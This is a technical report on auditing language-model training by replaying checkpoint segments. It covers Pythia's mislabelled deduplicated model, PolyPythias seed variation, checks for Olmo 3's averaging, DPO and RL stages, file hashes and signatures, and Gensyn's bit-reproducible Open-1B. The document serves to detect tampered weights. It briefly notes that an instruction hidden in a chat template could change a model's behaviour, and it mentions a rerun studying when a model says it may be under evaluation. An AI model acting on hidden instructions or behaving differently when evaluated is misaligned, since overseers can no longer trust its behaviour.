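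The auditor can't use one GPU and wait longer, because the weights, gradients and optimizer averages take about 16 bytes per weight. That comes to 192 gigabytes for this model, more than two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. The Pythia model with 1 billion weights needs only 16 gigabytes, and retraining one of its segments would take about 33 GPU-hours. Both are reasons for an outsider to start with that model.

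Finding the tolerance takes additional compute. Three replays of one segment of the largest model's training would take 1,200 GPU-hours. Nguyen and colleagues' method would need far more compute for a language model, because the auditor has to train a separate reference model for as many steps as the original. In their tests, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as one complete retraining, even though replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

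Replay time rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. In fine-tuning tests on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues measured about 3.6 seconds per step and 0.1 seconds to load a checkpoint. If a publisher saved full states twice as often, replaying one segment would take about half as long.

When a segment takes too much compute to replay, Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor ask the publisher to retrain it and save more checkpoints along the way. The auditor can then choose one of the shorter segments to replay. But the publisher's second run will also differ slightly from the first, so the auditor has to check that the second run ends within the tolerance of the original checkpoint.

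## What independent reproductions have found

An outsider retrained the start of a Pythia run. The resulting weights did not match the published ones exactly, but they were close enough to show that the model is probably labeled with the wrong training data. Other attempts have compared only test scores, or have trained new models from different random seeds.

Benchmark scores are the easiest result to match, because very different models can answer the same share of questions correctly. Even so, the groups that rebuilt the data mixture of Meta's first LLaMA model did not fully match its scores. A matching loss curve is stronger evidence, since the model's error has to fall in the same way throughout training, but the weights can still differ greatly. Only comparing the weights, allowing for reproduction error, tests whether the declared training text and settings produced a particular checkpoint.

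### The attempt on Pythia 2.8B

Kuditipudi and colleagues found traces of the ordinary Pile's training order in the final weights of pythia-2.8b-deduped, but no trace of the deduplicated order that its documentation describes. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent researcher tested what appears to be the same suspicion, that the model was trained on the ordinary Pile, by retraining it. The researcher trained two copies from the published starting weights, one on each version of the Pile. The copy that ended closer to the published checkpoint would suggest which dataset EleutherAI had used.

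The researcher measured both the distance between the weights and their cosine similarity. The similarity was above 0.99998 in every run of this model, mainly because the copies had barely moved from their common starting point. The distances are more informative:

| Hardware | Sequences per GPU in each round | Rounds per step | Distance, ordinary Pile | Distance, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
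| 8 A40 GPUs | 4 | 32 | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 8 A40 GPUs | 8 | 16 | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 8 A40 GPUs, newer software | 8 | 16 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| 8 A100 GPUs | 16 | 8 | 2.69 | 3.01 |
| 16 A40 GPUs | 8 | 8 | 2.36 | 2.63 |

The copy trained on the ordinary Pile was closer in all five set-ups, by 5 to 11 percent. The five results are not independent, because every run started from the same weights and used one of the same two datasets. But switching only the GPU type or the software changed the distances by at most about 0.02, so the gap of roughly 0.3 between the datasets is unlikely to be noise.

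The write-up gives no step number for these runs. They were probably much shorter than 1,000 steps, because separately trained Pythia models of this size are already less similar than this by step 1,000. Without the step number or the distance the weights moved, nobody can convert the results into the reproduction error that Choi and colleagues define.

The researcher also ran a control experiment on pythia-70m-deduped, whose label there was no reason to doubt. This time the deduplicated Pile gave the closer copy:

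| Step | Distance, deduplicated Pile | Distance, ordinary Pile | Extra distance with the wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | None visible |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 7% |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 | 30% |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 | 7% |

The gap between the two datasets kept growing, but after step 128 the reproduction error grew faster. By step 1,000, the copy trained on the right dataset was at a distance of 113 from the published weights, or about 37 percent of their overall size. Training on the wrong dataset increased that distance by only 7 percent. Pythia's extra checkpoints from the first 512 steps therefore made the test much more sensitive than its usual thousand-step spacing would have. This is direct evidence that closely spaced checkpoints are useful, although it comes from one small model in the most sensitive part of training.

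The results on data order are harder to explain. EleutherAI distributes the text both as separate documents and as an already shuffled stream. The researcher trained the small model on the stream in its existing order, and again with the training software's shuffling turned on. The two runs began with different text, yet after 128 steps they were almost equally far from the published checkpoint, at distances of 3.93 and 3.89. If one of these orders had been the original, the model trained on it should have been clearly closer.

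The deduplicated text in document form did worse, with a distance of 5.14, slightly more than the 5.06 for the wrong dataset. The test result therefore depends on how EleutherAI prepared the text as well as on which documents it contains. Separators between documents may partly explain the difference, since users have found none in the shuffled stream. An auditor who chose the wrong file for the right dataset could easily have accused EleutherAI of using the wrong data.

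The researcher calls the evidence for the ordinary Pile convincing but not conclusive, which is fair for the retraining alone. Combined with the p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ from Kuditipudi and colleagues, that evidence makes the error very likely. The two methods have little in common, since Kuditipudi and colleagues tested for traces of the data order in the finished model, while the researcher compared weights from early in training.

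### How the batch was divided

A Pythia batch has 1,024 sequences. EleutherAI trained the 2.8-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs, so each GPU could process 16 sequences in a single round. The researcher had at most 16 GPUs, so each one had to process its share in several rounds, adding up the gradients before the optimizer updated the weights, a technique called gradient accumulation.

Cutting the number of gradient accumulation rounds from 32 to 8 reduced the distance on the ordinary Pile from 3.75 to 2.36. Nothing else the researcher changed had nearly as large an effect, and the researcher concluded that gradient accumulation mattered most. With the deduplicated Pile, A40 and A100 GPUs both gave a distance of 3.00, and two programs for computing attention both gave 3.01.

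The table of runs doesn't fully support that conclusion. The A100 run used 8 rounds, like the best run, but its distance was 2.69, almost the same as the 2.72 for 16 rounds on the same number of A40s. Going from 16 rounds to 8 helped only when the number of GPUs also doubled. It is safer to conclude that how a batch is divided among GPUs and rounds can matter more than the type of GPU or the software version.

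Rounding is a plausible cause. Each GPU adds up the gradients from its own rounds before the GPUs combine their totals, so dividing the rounds differently among GPUs changes how the numbers are grouped, which can change the rounding. The researcher did not know the cause and quotes this explanation from Anthropic's Claude model. No experiment in the write-up tests it.

The effect is large enough to mislead an auditor. The copy trained on the wrong dataset with 16 GPUs had a distance of 2.63, while the copy trained on the right dataset with 8 GPUs and 16 rounds had a distance of 2.72. Any tolerance that included the second result would also have included the first. The researcher could tell the datasets apart only by testing both in the same set-up, which an auditor looking for an unknown edit can't do because they have no second dataset.

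Publishers could reduce this problem by recording exactly how they divided each batch. EleutherAI's instructions, in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, call for a total of 1,024 sequences per batch but let users divide them to suit their GPUs' memory. That flexibility is useful for training a similar model, but it adds avoidable error when replaying the original run.

### Two labels for one training run

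Before training anything, the researcher compared EleutherAI's repositories for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and found that several were corrupt. EleutherAI had uploaded models of this size five times, each time as a pair labelled standard and deduplicated. In the third pair, every checkpoint was a copy of the same final checkpoint from an earlier pair.

The current pythia-2.8b repository should contain the model trained on the ordinary Pile, but one set of its files holds the same weights as pythia-2.8b-deduped at every step. The other files repeat a single set of weights at every step, and those weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the final deduplicated model. For comparison, the similarity between the two oldest models of this size, one trained on each version of the Pile, is about 0.43.

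Kuditipudi and colleagues found nearly identical p-values for pythia-2.8b and pythia-2.8b-deduped, apparently because the files under both names come from one training run. Anyone who compared the pair to study the effect of removing duplicates would have been comparing a model with itself, or with a near copy.

Retraining also can't show why the label is wrong. EleutherAI may have trained the deduplicated model on the wrong text, or it may have trained both models correctly and uploaded one run under both names. The published weights would be the same in either case, but EleutherAI could check its own records to find out which happened.

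EleutherAI's staff helped with the investigation. Stella Biderman, who led the Pythia project, confirmed which of two software environments the original training had used, and EleutherAI began repairing the corrupt files. The write-up records no confirmation that the training data was wrong. The model's download page, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), tags it with the deduplicated Pile, but that copy of the page predates the finding.

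### The 2023 retraining and other errors in the records

EleutherAI had already replaced the entire suite once, on April 3, 2023. Besides the differences in batch size, the old models had inconsistent learning-rate schedules. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training for the two largest models, but only to 10 percent of its peak for the rest. Outsiders at Conjecture, an AI safety company, also noticed such inconsistencies. Their post *Basic facts about language models during training* reports that the Pythia team thought they were unlikely to affect the post's findings.

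In the new runs, EleutherAI used the same batch size and type of learning-rate schedule for every model size, saved more early checkpoints, and switched to FlashAttention, which computes attention faster. It found no difference in benchmark performance between the old and new models.

The weights were much less alike. The 2.8-billion-weight models already had the standard batch size and schedule, so FlashAttention is the only listed change that would have affected their training. The researcher who retrained this size also compared the old model trained on the ordinary Pile with the current pythia-2.8b-deduped, which probably had the same training data. The last column compares the two old models, which had different training data:

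| Step | Old standard and current "deduplicated" | Old deduplicated and current "deduplicated" | Old standard and old deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 16,000 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 64,000 | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.367 |
| 143,000 | 0.456 | 0.418 | 0.427 |

The current model's weights are always closer to those of the old standard model than to those of the other old model, which agrees with the retraining result. But the differences are small, and the researcher warns that the comparison is extremely noisy. At step 64,000, the two old models were more similar to each other than either was to the current one, even though they were trained on different data. So after a long run, the similarity between two models' weights is weak evidence of whether they were trained on the same text.

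The step labels on some archived models were deliberately doubled. According to *Pythia-2.8B*, an EleutherAI documentation page from the first suite, those models trained for 71,500 steps, but their labels run to 143,000 so that each label corresponds to the same number of training tokens at every model size.

Two of the current models may have another undocumented difference. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an outside guide to the checkpoints, reports that the settings for the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion weights left out an initialization value, so their training began from a different kind of random weights than at the smaller sizes. The guide cites a discussion in EleutherAI's repository, but the list of changes on EleutherAI's page for the 6.9-billion-weight model does not mention the difference. An auditor can avoid the problem by loading the published weights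 from step 0, but could not reproduce either run by generating new starting weights with the method used at the smaller sizes.

The guide reports a smaller discrepancy in the final files of pythia-70m-deduped. EleutherAI's documentation says the default download is exactly the checkpoint from step 143,000, but the hashes of the two match in only one of the two file formats. A later file conversion could have changed the hash without changing the weights, so an auditor should compare the weights themselves before drawing a conclusion.

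### PolyPythias

The PolyPythias show how much changing the random seed changes a Pythia model. EleutherAI and several universities trained nine new models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and published the results in 2025. The 45 runs used the original code, settings and data source. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was grouped into batches, so none of the new models should have the same weights as an original.

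Most of the runs were very similar. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests began to rise at around step 1,000 and ended at about the same level for models of the same size. The team also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity. This information became easier to read at similar times in every run.

But models with almost the same score often gave different answers to the same questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two models would agree on 40 percent of questions by chance and actually agree on 70 percent, kappa is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.5. For the PolyPythias, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. An auditor who has only benchmark results should therefore compare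 individual answers as well as total scores.

The two outliers were the largest-size runs with seeds 3 and 4, which had sudden rises in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Statistics calculated from their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell. The team tried to predict a model's final accuracy from these statistics but needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably.

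Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, counting the original, went wrong under a recipe that worked for the other eight. None of the forty runs of smaller models did. A faithful attempt to repeat a published run from a new seed could therefore fail to match its loss curve or benchmark scores through bad luck.

The comparison is flawed at the two smallest sizes, 14 million and 31 million weights. According to *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, the original models at these sizes were trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the new ones used the ordinary Pile. The project's front page had listed both originals as standard models. EleutherAI now places models labelled "deduped" alongside the new seeds at these sizes. The guide dates the name correction to late February 2026.

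The team calculated kappa by comparing each new model with the original, so the mix-up means that some of the disagreement at two of the five sizes could come from the training data instead of the seed. It probably had little effect on the team's main conclusion, because the team described a similar pattern across all sizes. EleutherAI's documentation, *Pythia-14M-deduped*, incorrectly states that the model has no counterpart trained on the ordinary Pile. According to the guide, there is one under the old name.

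PolyPythias is a replication by people close to the original project. Biderman and Hailey Schoelkopf, the Pythia paper's first two authors, also co-wrote PolyPythias, which Oskar van der Wal started during an internship at EleutherAI. The team therefore knew the code well, which is useful for studying random variation. In an audit, this closeness is a weakness, because a team that reuses the publisher's code and data files will also reproduce any undiscovered mistakes in them.

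The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* describes six additional models with 160 million weights, three that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. Every PolyPythias run has checkpoints at the same 154 points in training as an original Pythia run, so an outsider could test the same audit method on many honest runs and measure how often it raises a false alarm.

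### Evidence from other releases

*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* also used a new seed when retraining a Pythia model to study a temporary loss of one ability, so there was no reason to expect the retrained weights to match the published ones.

Donaghy and colleagues reproduced a published score for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without retraining it. They downloaded the checkpoint from the end of its first training stage, after 4 trillion tokens, and ran a standard set of tests on it. It scored 26.9 percent on MMLU, a broad exam with four-option questions, the same as Ai2 had reported. They ran the tests because Ai2 had not published five of the ten scores they needed to compare the model with Open-1B.

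The match is good evidence that the evaluation was reproducible, but much weaker evidence about the checkpoint's identity. Guessing would score about 25 percent, and Open-1B, a different model trained on a tenth as much text, scored 25.9. A test on which the model does far better than chance would distinguish it from other models more reliably, but even a perfect match there would not show how Ai2 trained it.

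Ai2 itself repeated the last part of OLMo 2's pretraining on the same 50 billion tokens in three different orders, for both the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models. At each size, Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text from one of the three models and tested whether they could identify its source by comparing the probabilities that all three assigned to the text. With 640 tokens, a little more than a page, the median p-value was about 0.006 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger ones. Training on the same text in a different order therefore leaves differences that an outsider can detect in a model's writing.

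These runs show that an auditor who rebuilds the data order incorrectly will end up with a measurably different model. They don't measure reproduction error, because Ai2 changed the order deliberately. Rebuilding the order can also require the publisher's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank Jiacheng Liu and Pete Walsh, two of OLMo 2's authors, for helping them reconstruct the training data.

The closest match differs for each attempt:

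| Attempt | Training | Closest match to the original |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* | Early steps of two Pythia models | Weights, closely but not exactly |
| EleutherAI's 2023 retraining | Full runs with some changed settings | Benchmark scores |
| PolyPythias | 45 full runs with new seeds | Benchmark scores and the course of training, except for two runs |
| *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* | First 10,000 steps with a new seed | Same temporary loss of an ability |
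| Donaghy and colleagues on OLMo 2 1B | None | One benchmark score, exactly |

None of these outside attempts repeated a full run of a model with 7 billion or more weights. Researchers have trained models of that size several times for other reasons. The PolyPythias paper describes a group that trained ten models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 7B, each on 210 billion tokens and with a different seed. The group saved 21 checkpoints per model but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot use them to measure how much the runs diverged.

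Fully rerunning an older release is not prohibitively expensive. At the speed assumed in the previous section, retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would take about 33,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $66,000. But the final weights would probably differ so much from the published ones that comparing them would reveal little about the data. The same money would pay for replaying individual segments of many models' training runs.

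Replaying a single step first would take much less compute than a longer replay. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* reports that EleutherAI's repositories now contain many more optimizer states than the older documentation suggests. The files sampled for the guide also include the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. The guide treats exact continuation as unproven until someone loads one of these states, runs the next step in the original software environment, and reproduces both the recorded loss and the resulting state.

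## From the last pretraining checkpoint to the released file

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think 32B through five more stages after the last pretraining checkpoint, and in three of them it also averaged the weights of several checkpoints. An auditor who had replayed all of pretraining would still have to check every later step, because an edit in any of them can change the released model.

Ettinger and colleagues describe the stages. Where they give no step count, dividing the amount of data by the batch size gives an approximate one:

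| Stage | Training data | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, used in two separate runs | 23,800 per run | Average of the two runs |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | 11,921 | Average of the last three checkpoints |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million prompts with answers | 10,800 per run | Weighted average of two runs |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | 1,560 | One run, chosen from several |
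| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | 750 | End of the run |

Ai2 publishes a dataset for every stage, as well as the checkpoints and logs that Ettinger and colleagues describe. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* still lists the logs as "coming soon", probably because Ai2 wrote it before the paper was finished.

The card also names the wrong fine-tuning and preference datasets, so an auditor who followed it would replay both stages incorrectly. It lists the data for the 7-billion-weight model, but Ettinger and colleagues give separate versions for the larger one. The European Open Source AI Index lists those versions in its entry for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 made by continuing the larger model's reinforcement learning. The two fine-tuning sets differ by about 14,500 prompts, or 0.6 percent, and the preference sets contain 150,000 and 200,000 pairs.

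### Mid-training and the first average

Ai2 started two mid-training runs from the same pretraining checkpoint. Both used the same mix of web text, mathematics, code, questions and instructions, but in different orders. An auditor can replay segments of either run in the same way as pretraining, but has to raise the learning rate at the start. Ai2 ended pretraining partway through its planned schedule, at a learning rate of about 0.00006, and began mid-training at about 0.0002 with no gradual increase. If a replay continued the old schedule, its first updates would be less than a third of the correct size.

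Ai2 then averaged the final weights of the two runs because the average did better on tests than either run. On a group of mathematics tests, for example, the runs scored 66.8 and 65.4, and their average scored 69.7.

Anyone can repeat this step by downloading the three files and averaging the first two. If a weight is 0.020 in one run and 0.024 in the other, it should be 0.022 in the result. The calculation needs no GPU, and a program can read the files piece by piece, so it can run on an ordinary computer with enough disk space.

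Only rounding should separate the auditor's average from the published one. Suppose all three files are in BF16. Rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. The rounding in the two parent files can therefore shift the auditor's average by up to half a gap, and the rounding of the published average can add another half. Every weight should match to within one gap, which is about 0.00012 for weights near 0.02. (If the two parent values are much larger than their average, the relevant gap is theirs.)

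This check is far more precise than any replay on ordinary hardware, so an edit to the average would be hard to hide. But an edit to one of the parents would pass the check and reach the average at half its size, so the auditor still has to replay segments of both runs.

### Long-context training

The next stage extended the model's context window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. About a third of the data came from long documents, mostly scientific papers, and the rest from the mid-training mix. Ai2 also changed how it built the training windows. It packed documents to avoid splitting them and masked attention between different documents. An auditor who applied the pretraining rules to the right documents would therefore reconstruct the wrong batches.

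Ai2 averaged the checkpoints from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921 to make the final base model, so it apparently saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens. The whole stage took about a day on 1,024 GPUs, including tests. Replaying 1,000 steps would therefore take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, or about $4,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

An averaged model has no optimizer state unless the publisher also averages the states. The next stage therefore probably began with Adam's running averages at zero. If so, an auditor can replay the first segment of that stage from the weights alone, as with the start of pretraining.

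### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers to prompts. These answers include long passages of reasoning, which Ai2 collected or generated with other models. Because the text is fixed before training, an auditor can replay this stage like pretraining. The auditor also needs to know how the program packed answers into windows of 32,768 tokens and which tokens it left out of the loss.

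*OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, contains checkpoints from an outside rerun of the first 100 steps of this stage, using Ai2's code, tokenized data and data order. The group saved the weights every 25 steps to study when the model starts to mention that it might be under evaluation. The rerun shows that the public materials are complete enough to start the stage, but the group reports no comparison with Ai2's weights. Ai2's runs took 36 hours on 256 GPUs each, so 100 steps take only about 85 GPU-hours.

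Ai2 trained with four different learning rates and merged two of the resulting models, those trained at 0.0001 and 0.00005. The merge was weighted, so one model may have counted for more than the other. An auditor who has all three files can work out the proportion. If A and B are the parents and S is the merged model, the share of A that fits best is

p = (S − B) · (A − B) / ‖A − B‖²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of differences weight by weight and adding the products. For example, if a model has two weights and A is (0.5, 0.2), B is (0.1, 0.4) and S is (0.4, 0.25), then S − B is (0.3, −0.15) and A − B is (0.4, −0.2). The top of the fraction is 0.15 and the bottom is 0.20, so p is 0.75. Three quarters of A plus one quarter of B gives exactly S.

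A wrong parent would almost never fit, because a single value of p has to match all 32 billion weights. If the best value of p leaves differences larger than rounding error, the published model is not a simple weighted average of those two files.

Ai2 chose the learning rates and the merge partly by comparing test scores and partly by asking the models informal questions. An auditor can't replay those judgements, but only needs to check how Ai2 made the model it chose.

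### Preference training

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour one. Ai2 used direct preference optimization (DPO). The answers came from two versions of Qwen 3, another developer's model. The version with 32 billion weights wrote the preferred answers, and the version with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. All the text is again fixed, so outsiders can replay this stage.

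For each pair, the program calculates

loss = −log σ( β × [ (log of the preferred answer's ratio) / (its length) − (log of the rejected answer's ratio) / (its length) ] )

An answer's ratio is its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 5. At the first step the two models are the same, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. A different first value in the training log would suggest that training did not start from the same weights as the frozen copy.

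Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, unlike the card for the final model, does not announce intermediate checkpoints. If there are none, the whole DPO stage is one segment of about 1,560 steps. Ai2 reports about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run, so a replay would take at most about 1,200 GPU-hours.

The very low learning rate allows a check that requires no training. The rate peaked at 0.00000007 and averaged about half that. Adam rarely moves a weight by more than the learning rate in one step, so a weight should move by at most about 0.000055 over the whole stage. BF16 values near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size should either look unchanged in the 16-bit file or move to a neighbouring value. A jump of two or more gaps would be very hard to explain with the declared settings, and an auditor can look for such jumps in every weight.

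The same arithmetic makes replay less informative here. If most of the larger weights look unchanged in the published file, a replay on the wrong pairs could also match them. An auditor would need a 32-bit checkpoint to compare these weights properly.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

In the last stage, the model trains on text it generates. It writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer a reward, then subtracts the group's average reward to get that answer's advantage. If two answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two good answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the program discards the group.

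An auditor who reruns this stage from the same starting weights and prompts will soon be training on different text. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and even with the same random numbers, a rounding difference can occasionally change which token it picks. The rest of that answer and its reward may then differ too.

In Ai2's system, the result also depended on timing. 160 GPUs generated answers while another 64 updated the weights. The generating GPUs received new weights mid-answer, so one version of the model could begin an answer and a later version finish it. Which answers went into each batch depended on which finished first. Random seeds don't control this timing, so rerunning the stage can't be expected to reproduce the published weights.

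An auditor could still replay the updates from a record of what the run generated. The record would need to include:

- The tokens of every prompt and answer, with their groups and batches
- The reward for each answer
- The probability that the generating program gave each token, because the update rule uses it to correct for differences between the generating and training programs
- The order of the updates, including any restarts, and the version of the weights that produced each token

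With this record and the optimizer state, the stage becomes ordinary training on fixed data. The record would also be fairly small. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of 768,000 answers over 750 steps. Ettinger and colleagues report an average length of about 14,600 tokens, so the answers contain roughly 11 billion tokens. Using 4 bytes for each token and another 4 for its probability, the record would take up about 90 gigabytes, less than two copies of the finished model.

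Replaying the updates would take much less compute than the original run, which used most of its compute to generate text. The final run used 224 GPUs for about five days, or 27,000 GPU-hours. The 64 training GPUs were idle for about three quarters of that time while answers were being generated, so the updates took about 1,900 GPU-hours.

The auditor should also check the record itself. About 80 percent of the prompts involve mathematics, code or precise instructions, and anyone can rerun the fixed-rule programs that calculate their rewards. For the remaining prompts, another language model gives a score. That model is public, so the auditor can rerun it too, but rounding could change some of the scores.

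Checking that the model really wrote the recorded answers is harder. One test uses the surprise of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Suppose the model gives one token a 90 percent chance and another 10 percent, so their surprises are 0.105 and 2.303 nats. Over many genuine samples, the average should be 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33. If someone had inserted text that used the rare token half the time, the average would be about 1.2. An auditor can use the nearest checkpoint to compare the total actual and expected surprise over whole answers. This would catch text that the model was unlikely to write, but a publisher could still generate thousands of genuine answers and record only the ones that pushed the model in a chosen direction.

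Olmo 3's release includes the prompts, settings and training code for this stage. The published checkpoints have names such as "step_300", and a short command lists them all. The number available varies between models, and Ai2 published only the last few for the related *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* because of "a checkpointing issue".

The paper does not list the samples that the model trained on separately among its released material. Ai2 has published large sets of generated answers, but says it used them to filter prompts for its reinforcement learning runs. Models wrote those answers before the training began, so they can't substitute for the training samples. Unless the training logs contain every sample, outsiders can't replay even one update of this stage.

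Without the samples, an auditor can rerun the stage and compare test scores. Ai2 did this with the 7-billion-weight model when it improved its software, and the new run took 6 days instead of 15 and performed similarly. The similar scores are encouraging evidence about the method but weak evidence of similar weights. The limit on how far each weight can move is also much less useful here, because at this stage's learning rate it is 0.0015, nearly thirty times the limit for preference training.

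### Converting the weights

Ai2 used its OLMo-core software up to supervised fine-tuning and a different program, Open Instruct, for the last two stages. The weights therefore changed file format in the middle of the process as well as before release. Conversion can rename, split or rearrange the blocks of weights, and often reduces their precision. An auditor who has the training checkpoint can check a conversion in three steps:

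1. Run the publisher's conversion program, or match the blocks by name and shape.
2. Round each training weight to the number format of the distributed file.
3. Compare the results bit by bit and count the differences.

Conversion involves no randomness, so the converted checkpoint and the released file should have identical weights. If they differ, the pattern of differences may explain why. A training weight of 0.49915 becomes 0.5 if the program rounds to the nearest BF16 value, but 0.49805 if it drops the extra digits. Differences of one BF16 step throughout the model therefore suggest another rounding rule. Large differences in a few blocks suggest an edit, and large differences everywhere suggest the wrong checkpoint. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, the obvious first comparison is between the highest-numbered checkpoint and the default download.

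One repository can contain several copies of the weights. Ai2's file list for the model after preference training shows two full sets, each about 64.5 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. They are probably the same weights in two file formats. An auditor should compare both with the training checkpoint, because different programs may load different sets.

Many users run versions with even less precision. If an 8-bit format divides the range from −0.127 to 0.127 into steps of 0.001, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.0005. An auditor who knows how the conversion was done can repeat it and look for an exact match, but one who knows only the format has to accept any change up to that size.

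The smaller files also need checking, including the tokenizer, the model's settings and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text that the model reads. Olmo 3's template adds a default instruction telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Someone could hide an instruction in the template that changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Hosting, hashes and signatures

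The files on a hosting site can change after publication. On Hugging Face, where Ai2 distributes its models, a user who requests a model by name gets the current version. Most changes are harmless, like the correction to the description of Olmo 3 Think 32B that nielsr proposed in *Add pipeline tag, update paper link and add homepage*. But publishers also replace weights. Ettinger and colleagues note that their results for K2-V2 come from an updated pretraining checkpoint, uploaded in January 2026. Someone who downloaded the model before then could get different results with the same code.

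Users can avoid unexpected changes by pinning a revision, which means asking for one exact version of the repository. The safest way is to give the version's commit identifier, a long number calculated from its contents and history. A branch name such as "step_300" is less reliable because the publisher can later move it to different files.

A file's hash offers similar protection wherever the file is stored. If the publisher prints the hash in a paper, anyone can confirm years later that a copy has not changed. A hash on the same page as the file is weaker evidence, because someone who took over the account could replace both.

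A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker who controls the hosting site but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a replacement file. The publisher can still sign two different versions, so users need to know which one they have.

None of these methods shows how the publisher trained the model. If the publisher changed a few weights by hand just before the first upload, the commit identifier, hash and signature would all be valid for the edited file. But they would prevent the publisher from quietly replacing the file after a failed audit and claiming that the auditor had tested a different file.

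## Training that can be replayed bit for bit

Gensyn trained Open-1B so that it could be replayed without reproduction error. An auditor who repeats a training step on a single computer should get exactly the same bits as the original cluster.

Gensyn released Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, in September 2026. It was trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics in 80,957 steps. Training took 27.8 days on 48 H100 GPUs, eight in each of six machines.

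### Making different processors round alike

Open-1B's arithmetic comes from RepOps, a library that Gensyn first described in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). Its main rule is to add numbers in the same order on every processor. A matrix multiplication, the most common large calculation in a language model, produces a table of numbers, each the sum of many products. RepOps fixes the order of addition within each sum, but a GPU can still work on thousands of sums at once because they don't affect each other.

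Most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications instead avoid the problem by multiplying 8-bit whole numbers and adding the products as 32-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so these sums are the same in any order. For one gradient in the attention layers, Donaghy and colleagues get the same effect with 64-bit fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a tiny unit. The rest of the model uses ordinary floating-point numbers and needs the fixed order.

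Different processors can also give different results for a single calculation. Some programs round only the final result of a × b + c, while others round the product first and then round again after the addition, as RepOps always does. For example, with three digits of precision, 1.23 × 1.45 + 0.002 is 1.7855, which rounds to 1.79. If the program rounds the product first, it gets 1.78, and adding 0.002 gives 1.782, which rounds back to 1.78.

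Averaging can also give different results on a CPU and a GPU, because one may divide by the count while the other multiplies by its rounded reciprocal. With three digits of precision, 8 divided by 3 is 2.67, but 8 times 0.333 is 2.66. The two methods agree when the count is a power of two, but Open-1B's training averages over six machines, so the program always multiplies.

Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs normally keep them. RepOps makes every processor follow Apple's convention.

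Random-number generators also differ between hardware makers, so RepOps calculates every random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The millionth number is then the same whether one processor generates the whole sequence or a thousand share the work. Open-1B's training adds no random noise, so this matters mainly for the starting weights.

### Adding the gradients from 48 GPUs

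For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows of text, or 24 per GPU. Each GPU processed its windows in six rounds of four and added up the gradients. The cluster then combined these sums from all 48 GPUs.

Standard communication software adds these results in an order that depends on the size and layout of the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues found that its totals within a machine differed from a sum on a single device by only about one part in 100 billion. Even that difference would make an exact comparison fail, so they wrote replacements that add in a fixed order.

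Within each machine, the program adds the gradients from the eight GPUs in ascending order. It then adds the machines' totals in pairs and combines the pairs. If A to F are the totals from the six machines, the calculation is:

((A + B) + (C + D)) + (E + F)

A single computer can later follow the same order by calculating the 48 GPUs' shares one after another. It also gets the same batches as the cluster, because Open-1B's data stream doesn't depend on the number of processors.

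### A hash for every step

After each step, the training program computed a hash of the weights, both of Adam's averages, the gradients and the batch. This check wouldn't work for Pythia, because even a harmless rounding difference would change the hash.

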